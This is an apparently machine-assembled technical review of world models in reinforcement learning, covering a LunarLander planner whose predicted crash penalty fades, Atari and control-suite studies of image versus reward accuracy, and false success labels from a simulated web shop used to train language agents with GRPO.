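The world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the type of latent dynamics model that the Dreamer systems use. Its latent state consists of 256 numbers for memory and 16 for the current moment. The model predicts observations, rewards and endings. As in DreamerV3, the reward and ending outputs train only on states corrected by a real observation. The reward output uses plain squared error on unscaled rewards.

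Smolyanskiy and Shock fly the lander with a planner based on the cross-entropy method. At each real step, the planner draws 384 random sequences of 25 actions, runs them through the model and keeps the 48 with the highest scores. It then draws new sequences that resemble those 48. After four rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence.

The reward part of the score is

$$0.2\sum_{k=1}^{25} 0.97^{\,k-1}\,\hat r_k$$

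where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward $k$ steps ahead. Another term, with a weight of 2.5, uses the predicted probability of an ending. That probability alone can't tell the planner whether it is heading for a crash or a landing, since both end the episode. It has to get that from the predicted reward.

The score also has no factor like the $c_t$ in DreamerV3's target, so the planner keeps adding predicted rewards after the model has predicted an ending. A plan that crashes at step 10 is still scored on 15 more steps of flight. As with the fallen robot in the Hopper example, the model has no recorded rewards to learn from for steps after an ending.

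### What the planner loses when the penalty fades

For recorded crashes, where the true reward is −100, the model predicts about −80 if it receives the observation of the crash. If it starts 25 steps earlier and imagines the rest, it predicts only −7 to −10 for the same step.

The score weights a reward 25 steps ahead by 0.2 × 0.97²⁴, or about 0.096. The right-hand column below shows how much extra shaping reward a crashing plan would need on each of the 24 steps before the crash to cancel the penalty.

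| Reward predicted for the crash | Effect on the plan's score | Extra shaping reward per step that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (true value) | −9.6 | 2.8 |
| −80 (crash observed) | −7.7 | 2.2 |
| −10 (crash imagined) | −0.96 | 0.28 |
| −7 (crash imagined) | −0.67 | 0.19 |

A perfect landing earns 161 points of shaping reward, and the average recorded episode lasts 207 steps, so a typical rate is about 0.8 points per step. At that rate, a plan that ends in a crash can outscore a safe one if it earns shaping reward about a third faster. If the model predicted −80 for the crash, the crashing plan would have to earn almost four times as much shaping reward as the safe one. The planner's choice therefore depends mostly on shaping reward, and the crash penalty only matters when plans would otherwise have similar scores.

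Small errors in the imagined flight path are enough to cause some of this fading. A lander descending at 5 metres per second moves 10 centimetres per step, so a 10-centimetre error in its height shifts the crash by one step. If there is a 10% chance of a crash at this exact step, the best prediction under squared error is about −10. The model could also be spreading the rest of the penalty over neighbouring steps, where the planner would still count much of it. The prediction for the crash step alone can't rule that out.

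Some of the fading would occur even in a perfect model. The simulator generates new hills around the pad for every episode, and their heights aren't in the observation, so the observation doesn't determine when a lander coming down off the pad will hit the ground. The engines also push with a random force. And because the comparison uses only steps where a crash really happened, a well-calibrated forecast made half a second earlier would look too optimistic. It is hard to say how much of the gap between −80 and −10 is avoidable error.

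Other RSSMs also predict rewards much better with observations than without them. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained such models on four simulated control tasks and ran each for 50 steps from 1,000 starting states. They took the same actions in the simulator and compared the rewards. The predictions were accurate when real observations kept updating the latent state, but in pure imagination the models consistently predicted too much reward.

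Berger and colleagues think this happens because imagined rollouts drift toward situations that were common in training, which for a trained agent tend to be good ones. Their main evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, and they describe the drift as an observation rather than a firm finding. They also found that disagreement among several copies of the dynamics model stayed low or fell as the rollouts moved further from reality, so a method like MOReL could miss the problem. An imagined lander might drift back toward ordinary flight in the same way, since crashes make up so little of the recordings. But the four tasks in *Biased Dreams* reward nearly every step, so they don't test whether a single large penalty disappears for this reason.

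### Landing on shaping reward alone

A planner that mostly ignores crashes can still land quite well, because the shaping reward already discourages most of the behaviour that leads to them. Suppose the lander is well above the ground, falling straight toward the pad at 5 metres per second. The masses and forces in *lunar_lander.py* imply that the main engine can decelerate it at about 17.5 m/s², before subtracting gravity. After half a second of full thrust, the lander is falling 8.75 metres per second slower than it would be in free fall, which adds about 117 points of shaping reward. It is also 2.2 metres higher, which loses 33 points, and it has burned 7.5 points of fuel. Braking therefore earns about 76 points more than free fall, even without counting the crash.

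The shaping reward rewards the lander for approaching the pad in a straight line, even if there is a hill in the way, and only the −100 penalty for crashing discourages that path. The lander may also be unable to avoid a crash that is predicted only half a second ahead, because in that time the engine can reduce its speed by only about 3.7 metres per second after subtracting gravity.

These conditions make LunarLander a mild test of missing terminal rewards. In a task without reward shaping, a planner using the same model would have almost no predicted reward to guide it until the ending was a few steps away.

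### Five collapses in eight runs

The study's other main result is that a world model can become much worse for planning as training continues. In five of eight training runs, the planner's real performance collapsed late in training while the validation loss, the model's error on recordings held out of training, kept improving. The fading might seem to explain this decline.

An earlier version of the paper followed one such run in detail. Smolyanskiy saved 100 checkpoints and flew 20 real episodes with each. Averaged over seven neighbouring checkpoints, the return peaked at +153 around epoch 310 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It fell sharply after epoch 380, and the checkpoint from epoch 405 averaged −55. Choosing a checkpoint by its prediction errors would have given these results:

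| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Epoch chosen | Average real return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest smoothed real return | 310 | +153 |
| Lowest validation loss | 470 | +79 |
| Lowest one-step reward error | 470 | +79 |
| Lowest observation error 25 steps ahead | 495 | +56 |
| Lowest error in total reward over 25 steps | 460 | +3 |

Each of the lower four returns has a standard error of roughly 20 to 25 points, so their order means little, but all are well below the peak. The last row's low return is the most surprising, because total reward over 25 steps is close to what the planner uses. One likely reason for it is that the error is averaged over recorded actions, mostly in ordinary flight, while the planner tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates.

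But the faded crash penalty doesn't explain the collapse, because Smolyanskiy and Shock found the same error in runs whose planners kept working. The error may still have made all of the planners worse, or made some of them more likely to fail once another fault appeared. An oracle substitution could measure this by giving the planner the true terminal reward for each imagined plan, changing nothing else, and recording how much the real return improves.

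Training with the same data, settings and random seed collapsed on one graphics card but not on another. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, but different cards can round numbers slightly differently, and over hundreds of epochs those differences can grow into a different model. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe is safe. Eight runs are also too few to say how common collapse is, since five collapses in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

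It's also unclear whether policies trained in imagination would collapse along with the planner, because Smolyanskiy and Shock only trained them in checkpoints from before the collapse. They used nine checkpoints from one run, with 15-step rollouts. The best policy from each checkpoint averaged between +141 and +223 in the real simulator, compared with +193 for a policy trained on 65 times as much real experience. The highest average came from a checkpoint at epoch 100, when the planner was still doing poorly, so planning performance isn't a reliable guide to how well a model trains policies. These averages are somewhat inflated, because each belongs to the best of 20 saved policies, chosen by testing them in the real simulator.

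### Searching for a warning sign

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for any measurement that could predict a collapse without flying the lander. They took 27 measurements logged for every run, including validation losses, prediction errors for observations and rewards, and properties of the latent dynamics. They summarized each one in four ways (its average over training, final value, largest drop from an earlier peak, and overall change), which gave 108 candidates.

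None of the candidates passed a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs many times and checks how often a candidate matches the shuffled outcomes as closely as the real ones. The search also failed a test on held-out results, which had not been used to choose the candidates.

The permutation test is necessary because, with only eight runs, a measurement can separate the collapsed runs from the healthy ones by chance. There are 56 ways to choose which five of the eight runs collapsed, so a measurement unrelated to collapse has a 1 in 28 chance of placing the collapsed runs either all above or all below the healthy ones. Among 108 such measurements, about four would be expected to do this, and a graph of any of them would look convincing. Eight runs are also too few to rule out a warning sign, because a real one of moderate strength would be hard to distinguish from chance.

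Similar gaps between prediction and planning appear with other models. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that have no reward head and score each plan by how close its predicted outcome comes to a goal image. Continued training reduced prediction error in all 18 configurations but significantly improved the planner's choices in only 7.

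Much of the prediction error was harmless because it was the same for every plan and didn't change their order. Lu and colleagues therefore measured only the error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the scores. The reduction in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in the planner's choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in ordinary prediction error. A faded crash penalty is part of this harmful remaining error because it raises the scores only of plans that crash.

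The better measure can't be computed from recordings alone, because it requires running 128 candidate plans from each starting state in the simulator to see what they really lead to. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of three separately trained models, which raised success on a block-pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%. However, averaging wouldn't restore a penalty that all three models underestimate.

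Measurements made without running the planner can still be useful for other questions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) computes a "plannable range" offline and uses it to predict whether a planner will succeed on at least 95% of attempts at a task or at most 30%. The prediction was right for seven of eight new tasks. Telling easy tasks from hard ones is less demanding than finding the point in a training run where a model stops working.

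### What remains of the Reward Observability Fraction

The withdrawn measure starts from a reasonable idea. The model's latent state has 272 numbers, and some changes to them affect the observations it predicts, now or within the next 25 steps. Call these directions observable. Other changes have no effect on any predicted observation. The Reward Observability Fraction (ROF) is the share of the reward head's sensitivity that lies in the observable directions:

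$$\text{ROF} = \frac{\lVert P\,\mathbf r\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf r\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbf r$ lists how much the predicted reward changes when each latent number changes slightly, and $P$ keeps only the part of $\mathbf r$ in observable directions. If the latent state had two numbers, and the observations depended only on the first while the reward depended equally on both, the ROF would be 0.5.

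The earlier version reported a rank correlation of −0.71 between ROF and real return, meaning that lower ROF went with better planning. However, all 100 checkpoints came from a single run, and the returns were smoothed. Two curves that change slowly over the same training run can easily correlate by chance. In the current version, correlations within individual runs ranged from −0.55 to +0.32 across eight LunarLander runs.

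The value for a single checkpoint was also mostly noise. When Smolyanskiy and Shock recomputed ROF from 64 sampled states instead of 128, the average barely changed, but individual checkpoints shifted by a mean of 0.009, close to the standard deviation of 0.011 over an entire run.

A more basic problem is that ROF depends on the units of the latent numbers. In the two-number example, tripling the scale of the first number and adjusting the rest of the model to match leaves every prediction the same but lowers ROF from 0.5 to 0.1. Smolyanskiy and Shock corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the latent state so that it varies equally in all directions across the validation data. In 22 LunarLander runs, ROF was between 0.20 and 0.37 before the correction and between 0.85 and 0.93 after it. Most of the reward head's sensitivity to information hidden from the observations was to changes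 that hardly ever occur, which is why it had appeared to rely mainly on that information before the correction.

The prediction also failed after whitening. The correlations with real return in LunarLander became positive, ranging from +0.03 to +0.77, so a rule based on the original claim would now choose the wrong checkpoints.

The proposed explanation for the claim also failed. It was that real observations keep correcting errors in the observable directions, so a reward head that relies on those directions would degrade most when the corrections stop. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested this by adding errors to the latent state and then feeding the model true observations. After ten steps, 64% to 93% of the error in observable directions remained, compared with 11% to 17% of the error in the other directions. The encoder directly resets only 16 of the 272 numbers in the latent state. The memory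 holds the rest, and it tends to preserve whatever affects the observations.

ROF still describes something about a model. When Smolyanskiy and Shock restricted the reward head to the 16 numbers that the encoder sets, ROF rose from 0.196 to 0.285 and its whitened version from 0.836 to 0.881. The underlying algebra also holds. If the reward depends on anything outside the observable directions, two latent states can lead to the same predicted observations but different predicted rewards. Accurate predicted observations therefore can't guarantee accurate predicted rewards, even when the observations are eight numbers rather than an image.

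### A task with no ending to predict

For comparison, Smolyanskiy and Shock trained the same kind of model on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. According to Gymnasium's *Reacher*, the reward at every step is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a small penalty for large movements. The task has no terminal states, and every episode stops after 50 steps.

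A small network could explain 99.98% of the variation in this reward from the current observation and action, compared with 29% in LunarLander. In the Reacher run that the earlier version describes, real performance rose almost steadily through training without collapsing, so choosing a late checkpoint by its prediction error would have worked. ROF was no more dependable in Reacher, where its correlation with real return was positive before whitening and negative after it in each of eight runs.

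Reacher also has shorter episodes, simpler physics and no obstacles to hit, so comparing it with LunarLander does not establish that the terminal rewards caused the trouble. A closer comparison would keep the lander and change only its reward, for example by removing the ±100 at the end, and then train enough runs to see whether collapses become less common.

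## The case for image quality: Atari and continuous-control experiments

In the lander experiments, the planner got worse even as the model's prediction error kept falling. By contrast, one well-known study found that agents scored higher when their models predicted images accurately, and that reward accuracy hardly mattered. Another well-known study set a record for world-model agents on Atari games in 2024 by generating better frames.

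### Predicting images as well as rewards

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar et al., 2020) compares five kinds of world model on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, balance a pole or catch a ball. All five models take 64 × 64 images as input and predict rewards, and four also predict future images. Those four differ in whether they carry the simulation forward as images or latent states, and in whether the reward predictor takes images or latent states as input.

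The models are used for planning, not for training a policy. A planner like the one in the lander study compares sequences of 12 actions by their predicted rewards. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the models don't have to predict endings. Each step earns between 0 and 1 points, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

When each model collected its own data, the reward-only model had the lowest score on five of the seven tasks. It averaged 102 points on the running task "cheetah", while a model that predicts images and simulates in latent states averaged 426. Babaeizadeh and colleagues then made this second model predict only the centre of each image, or a shrunken copy, while still giving it the whole image as input. Its scores generally rose with the number of pixels it had to predict.

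The reward-only network's small size does not seem to explain its poor results. It was about 65 to 100 times smaller than the others, but when the researchers switched off image prediction in the full-size latent model, that model did worse overall than the small network.

Predicting images seems to have helped partly by improving the reward predictions. To compare the models fairly, Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained them all on the pooled recordings from every run. The table compares the reward-only model with the latent model that also predicts images. Each score is the 90th percentile of 100 episodes, so it reflects a good episode rather than an average one.

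| Task | Score, rewards only | Score, images and rewards | Reward error, rewards only | Reward error, images and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 217 | 502 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| Reacher | 996 | 994 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 258 | 413 | 0.415 | 0.118 |
| Cartpole, balance | 415 | 543 | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| Finger | 171 | 373 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Ball in cup | 985 | 996 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
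| Walker | 300 | 552 | 0.226 | 0.137 |

The model that predicted images had a lower reward error on all seven tasks. It also scored much higher on five of them, and on the other two, both models scored close to the maximum. Because the same model had both accurate images and accurate rewards, the result doesn't show which matters more. A frame shows where the whole body is, so a model that has to predict frames learns far more about the body's position than one that predicts only a single reward.

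### Two readings of one study

The claim that image accuracy matters more than reward accuracy comes from a different experiment in the same paper. Babaeizadeh and colleagues shrank two of the models to several sizes, let each version collect its own data, and calculated how prediction errors correlated with score across the versions. A correlation near −1 means versions with lower error scored higher.

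| Task | Image model: image error | Image model: reward error | Latent model: image error | Latent model: reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole, swing up | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Cartpole, balance | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Walker | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| Finger | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
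| Ball in cup | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

Here the "image model" carries its simulation forward as images. Image error correlated with score at −0.7 or stronger in 8 of the 14 cases, while in 10 of 14 a higher reward error went with a *better* score. Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) emphasize this finding in Google's summary of the work, *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

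DreamSmooth cites the same paper for the opposite point, that accurate reward prediction goes with good performance. That reading comes from the experiment with shared data, where models with lower reward error scored higher on five of the seven tasks. But each correlation rests on only five models, and only the one for cheetah (−0.98) is clearly stronger than chance would produce. The cited paper gives no matching figures for image error on the shared data, so it never compares the two errors under equal conditions.

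One likely reason for the odd result with self-collected data is that an agent's skill changes how hard its rewards are to predict. If an agent never earns a reward, a head that always predicts zero makes no errors. If another agent earns 1 point on half of its steps and its head can't predict which half, the best constant prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The second agent is far better but has the higher reward error. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest instead that a model that fits its own data too closely leads the planner back to familiar states. Under either explanation, the positive correlations aren't evidence that reward errors are harmless.

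The image result is harder to dismiss. Images of a moving body should also be harder to predict than images of a still one, which would push the correlations between image error and score upward too, yet most of them were negative. However, the versions differed mainly in size, and a smaller network probably predicts everything less well, including the movement that the planner depends on. Image error may therefore have just measured how good the whole model was. Image error also had almost no relation to scores on the finger task, even though those scores varied a lot between sizes of the image model.

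Perfect predictions didn't guarantee a good score either. When the planner used the real simulator, it scored only 85 on reacher, which gives a reward only when the arm reaches its target. The reward-only model averaged 588 there and the latent model 768. The planner looks only 12 actions ahead, so until the arm is close to the target, a perfect model predicts zero reward for every plan and the planner can't tell which is better. The learned models may have also predicted some reward for positions near the target, much as DreamSmooth does on purpose.

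### How DIAMOND generates frames

*Diffusion for World Modeling*, subtitled *Visual Details Matter in Atari*, makes its case with an agent called DIAMOND. Its world model is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the system adds random noise to the next frame of a recorded game. The network $D$ receives the noisy frame $\tilde x_{t+1}$, along with the last four frames and actions, and learns to recover the clean one by minimizing

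$$\lVert D(\tilde x_{t+1},\, x_{t-3},\dots,x_t,\, a_{t-3},\dots,a_t) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in three steps. A single step tends to produce the average of the possible next frames. In *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably, that average shows a blurred opponent. With several steps, the model produces a sharp image of one possible move.

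DIAMOND predicts rewards and endings with a separate network that has a memory and takes the sequence of frames and actions as input. The network classifies each step as a gain, a loss or neither, without predicting the size of the reward, and estimates whether the episode has ended. Losing a life counts as an ending in training. One training update takes 115 milliseconds for this network, compared with 88 for the diffusion model.

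As in IRIS, the policy takes generated frames as input, and here the reward network does too. If the model draws an object wrongly, the agent may choose the wrong action and receive the wrong reward.

### A few pixels in *Asterix*

The researchers tested DIAMOND on Atari 100K, the 26-game benchmark also used in the HarmonyDream experiments. They scaled each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The interquartile mean in the table averages only the middle half of the results, so a few very high scores can't dominate it. STORM is a transformer-based variant of DreamerV3. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, searches through possible futures with a learned model that generates no images.

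| | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 | 25,558 |
| *Breakout* | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 | 414 |
| *Road Runner* | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 | 17,751 |
| *Bank Heist* | 53 | 649 | 641 | 20 | 351 |
| *Battle Zone* | 13,074 | 12,250 | 13,540 | 4,702 | 13,871 |
| Mean, all games | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
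| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.05 |

DIAMOND's mean of 1.46 was the highest at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a world model. To explain the gain, *Diffusion for World Modeling* compares frames from DIAMOND and IRIS after training both on the same recordings of expert play. In *Asterix*, IRIS changed an enemy into a reward and back again between frames. In *Road Runner*, the small blue dots that the player collects appeared and disappeared. In *Breakout*, the bricks and the score changed between frames when nothing in the game had caused it. DIAMOND made none of these mistakes in the examples shown, and in *Breakout* it reliably added 7 to the displayed score when the ball broke a red brick.

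Some of these errors involve only a few pixels, so they barely affect an average over the whole image. Suppose a reward dot covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a grey image, and the model erases it, changing each pixel's brightness by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error is then 4 × 0.25/4,096, or about 0.00024. Brightening every pixel in the image by 0.016 gives about the same error but has no effect on the game.

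The examples therefore support the claim that accuracy helps in the pixels that matter for the task, but not the broader claim that image quality helps in general. The pixels that matter include more than those that show a reward being earned. In *Breakout*, the ball earns nothing until it hits a brick, but the player needs to know where it is to return it. The study didn't test the broader claim, which would require adding equal amounts of error to the background and to the important objects and comparing the resulting agents.

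The scores are also inconclusive. DIAMOND did much worse than DreamerV3 in *Bank Heist* and *Battle Zone*, and *Breakout* alone accounts for more than a third of its lead in mean score. Its interquartile mean is almost the same as STORM's. EfficientZero scored far higher than DIAMOND in *Asterix* and *Breakout*, two of the three games that are supposed to depend on visual detail. EfficientZero also chooses its moves with a search that takes a lot of computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two kinds of model. But its results show that an agent can handle small objects without generating images of them.

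Average pixel error can reveal little about how well an agent will score. In another of the study's tests, on *Breakout*, DIAMOND's frames drifted from the real ones by similar amounts with one noise-removal step and with three, but the agents scored 51 with one step and 133 with three. The one-step result comes from a single training run, and in *Asterix* the one-step agent scored higher, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

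Frames can also look right while showing the wrong consequence of an action. The researchers trained the diffusion model on recordings of motorway driving, where it beat IRIS and DreamerV3 on all three measures of image quality. When they gave it a command to slow down, the car in front came closer, because the model had learned to associate braking with stopped traffic. An agent trained in this model might learn that braking brings it closer to a collision. The researchers didn't train one, and the image scores don't measure how useful the model would be for learning to drive.

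### Planning without pictures

The best-known counterexample is MuZero, introduced before either study in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Its model never predicts an observation. One network turns recent frames or board positions into a hidden state. A second takes this state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third outputs a value for a hidden state and a probability for each possible next action. MuZero uses these networks to search through many sequences of future moves before choosing each move.

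The training loss adds up three errors over five imagined steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell(\text{reward}_k) + \ell(\text{value}_k) + \ell(\text{policy}_k)\right]$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Nothing requires the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

MuZero set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human level. It also matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although it had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given. In Go, it played as well as a search with a perfect model, even when its searches ran 100 times longer than during training.

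MuZero has no continuation head. Unlike AlphaZero, which stops its search when a game ends, MuZero can keep searching past the end. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the end of the game as a state that the game never leaves, and the network must learn to keep predicting the same value there. A mistake about an ending therefore appears as a wrong reward or value.

But MuZero's Atari record took 20 billion frames, about 50,000 times as many as Atari 100K allows. On that benchmark, MuZero's mean score was 0.56, well below DIAMOND's 1.46. EfficientZero raised the mean to 1.94 with several changes, including training the model to predict the representation of the next observation. With enough data, rewards and values may be sufficient to build a good model, but they provide little information per step.

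### When two models are interchangeable

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues worked out what a model has to get right for this kind of planning. The basic update is the one-step target, $r + \gamma v(s')$, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the next states the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update in every state for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets.

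For example, suppose an action earns 1 point and then leads with equal probability to a red room or a blue room. Either room is worth 10 points from there on, and the discount factor is 0.9. The action's correct value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A model that always predicts the red room gets the image wrong half the time but still gives the correct value. A second model generates both rooms perfectly and with the right probabilities but predicts no reward for the action, so it gives a value of 9. If another action is worth 9.5, an agent using the second model will wrongly choose it.

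The equivalence depends on the task. If the red room becomes worthless and the blue one is still worth 10, the correct update is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but the model that always predicts red gives 1. A model trained only on what matters for one reward may therefore be useless for another, which is a good reason to train a model meant for many tasks to predict observations.

Grimm and colleagues show how quickly this freedom shrinks as the model has to give correct updates for more value functions. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 independent transition probabilities. If the rewards are known and the updates must be correct for all policies and five linearly independent value functions, at most 200 of those probabilities remain free. With ten such functions, only the true model meets the requirement.

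The principle matters most when a model is too small to learn everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can fail to produce a value-equivalent model, even when the network could represent one. They compared this method with training for value equivalence on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models. The environments were simple, and the researchers had to choose the value functions in advance, which is harder when nobody yet knows which states are worth reaching.

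### Dreamer without a decoder

Recent work keeps the large amount of information in observations but stops predicting pixels. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed the image decoder from DreamerV3. A feature extractor turns each frame into a list of numbers $u_t$, and a predictor has to guess this list from the memory $h_t$, which doesn't yet contain the frame. The loss is

$$-\cos(u_t, \hat u_t)$$

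where $\hat u_t$ is the guess, so it is lowest when the two lists point in the same direction. The obvious way to cheat is to give every frame the same features. To discourage this, the loss treats $u_t$ as a fixed target, and the predictor learns faster than the feature extractor.

Hauri and Zenke tested the system in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game with rare rewards that was also used in the DreamSmooth experiments. The Crafter score gives extra weight to achievements that agents rarely reach.

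| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with image prediction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward loss doesn't shape the latent state | 12.7% |
| Neither image nor feature prediction | 3.2% |

The last row is strong evidence against training a world model on rewards and endings alone. That version kept both heads and their losses, but its score fell to about a fifth of the full system's. Stopping the reward loss from shaping the latent state lowered the score much less. In a game with so few rewards, the latent state seems to get most of its useful information from predicting observations, although the rewards help too.

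Dreamer-CDP's Crafter score is slightly higher than DreamerV3's, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Its total reward is lower, at 9.8 compared with 11.7. The DreamerV3 figures come from earlier publications, so differences in setup could have affected the comparison.

Two other systems from March 2026 also drop the decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) matches the latent state to features of the current image and keeps the predictors for reward and continuation. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) predicts the features of the next image, as Dreamer-CDP does. Its agent performed about as well as strong existing agents on the DeepMind Control Suite and better on navigation tasks that require a long memory. Its tests suggest that the improvement comes from predicting the next step, not from reconstructing images.

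### Image prediction as a target and as a measure

Even if rewards matter more than pixels, a model should not learn from rewards alone. With limited data, predicting observations makes the latent state much more useful, and in the control tasks it was also associated with better reward predictions. The Crafter results show that the observations don't have to be pixels.

The objection to relying on image quality still applies to judging a finished model. Average image error gives the same weight to a missing reward dot as to a slight change in brightness, so it can't show which of two models will train the better agent. It can still help when the models share a design and differ mainly in size, as in the control experiments, where rewards often depend on large, visible movements. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem objective mismatch, meaning that a model's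 predictive accuracy need not correspond to how well it controls a system.

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of world models for robots, points out that a model can respond correctly to actions and still mislead a policy that acts on generated frames if those frames show physically implausible scenes. For DIAMOND, a better test than average image error would be whether the objects that affect the agent's choices are in the right place and stay consistent from frame to frame.

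None of this evidence shows that good images can make up for wrongly predicted endings. The control tasks have no early endings. DIAMOND and Dreamer-CDP predict endings, but neither study measures how often those predictions are wrong or how much the mistakes hurt the agent's performance.

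## A simulated web shop: false successes in a text world model

In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a world model mispredicts outcomes and how the mistakes harm the agent. They trained language agents in a simulated web shop, replayed the agents' clicks in the real one, and compared the outcomes. The simulated pages offered the wrong options in most of the attempts they examined. Only a small share of the final outcomes were wrong, but correcting them changed what the agents learned.

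### The shop and its simulator

The real shop is itself a program. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built it from 1.18 million products listed on Amazon. An agent receives a written request, types search queries, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and clicks "buy now", which ends the episode. The only reward comes at that point:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + (1 \text{ if the price is within the limit})}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

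The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. One task asks for a quick-release, hands-free phone accessory for wireless charging, in a particular colour and style, for under $70. That makes six requirements, so an agent that buys the right product but doesn't select the style gets a reward of 5/6. Mao and colleagues count only a full reward of 1 as a success, and they train on the same all-or-nothing outcome. They use a version of the shop with 1,000 products and stop each attempt after 15 actions.

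Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the simulator in *From Word to World* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on 70,000 shopping sessions recorded with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given the session so far and the agent's next action, the model writes the next page and predicts whether the task has succeeded. Together, the two predictions exactly matched the real shop 79% of the time, compared with more than 99% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Search results caused most of the errors, because the model has to guess which products a query will return.

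The agent's own click ends the episode, so the simulator has little opportunity to end it at the wrong time. But it can easily be wrong about whether the purchase meets the request. Li and colleagues saw little sign of this error when they tested seven agents that had never trained in the simulator. On average, the agents succeeded on 21.8% of tasks in the simulator, and the same actions succeeded on 20.1% in the real shop.

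### How one label changes eight advantages

Mao and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter language model as the shopping agent, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Unlike DreamerV3, GRPO has no critic. Instead, the agent makes eight attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

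Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the simulator labels one a success. The average reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The false success gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, although the true advantages are all zero. The agent learns to repeat one failed attempt and avoid seven others that were no worse.

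Now suppose the simulator labels all eight failures as successes. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero, as it would be with the true labels. This happened with a request for grey, medium-sized women's shorts. The simulator confirmed all eight purchases, but the real shop rejected them all.

The formula treats the two kinds of error alike. One false failure among eight real successes gets −2.65, and the other attempts get +0.38. Any difference in the total harm therefore has to come from how often each error occurs and which groups it falls in. (The implementation weights each attempt by its number of actions, so its figures differ somewhat from these.)

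The policy can still change when all the advantages are zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model, and this term still applies when the rewards are all equal.

A single wrong label can also do harm in a group with real successes. One task asks for a 3.5-ounce product for seasoning meat or seafood, for under $20. Six of the eight attempts bought a suitable product. Another attempt opened a suitable meat rub, went back to the search page, and bought a children's protein shake priced at $100. The agent had clicked "3.5 ounce" twice on a page that listed only larger sizes, and the simulator labelled the purchase a success. That label gave the attempt an advantage of +0.24, which would have been −1.64 with the true label.

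### Replaying 9,216 attempts

To find out how common such errors are, Mao and colleagues took nine saved copies of the agent from different points in training. Three came from a run that used only the simulator, and six from runs that checked some of the simulated outcomes in the real shop. Each copy attempted the same 128 tasks eight times each, making 9,216 attempts in total. They then repeated every recorded action in the real shop.

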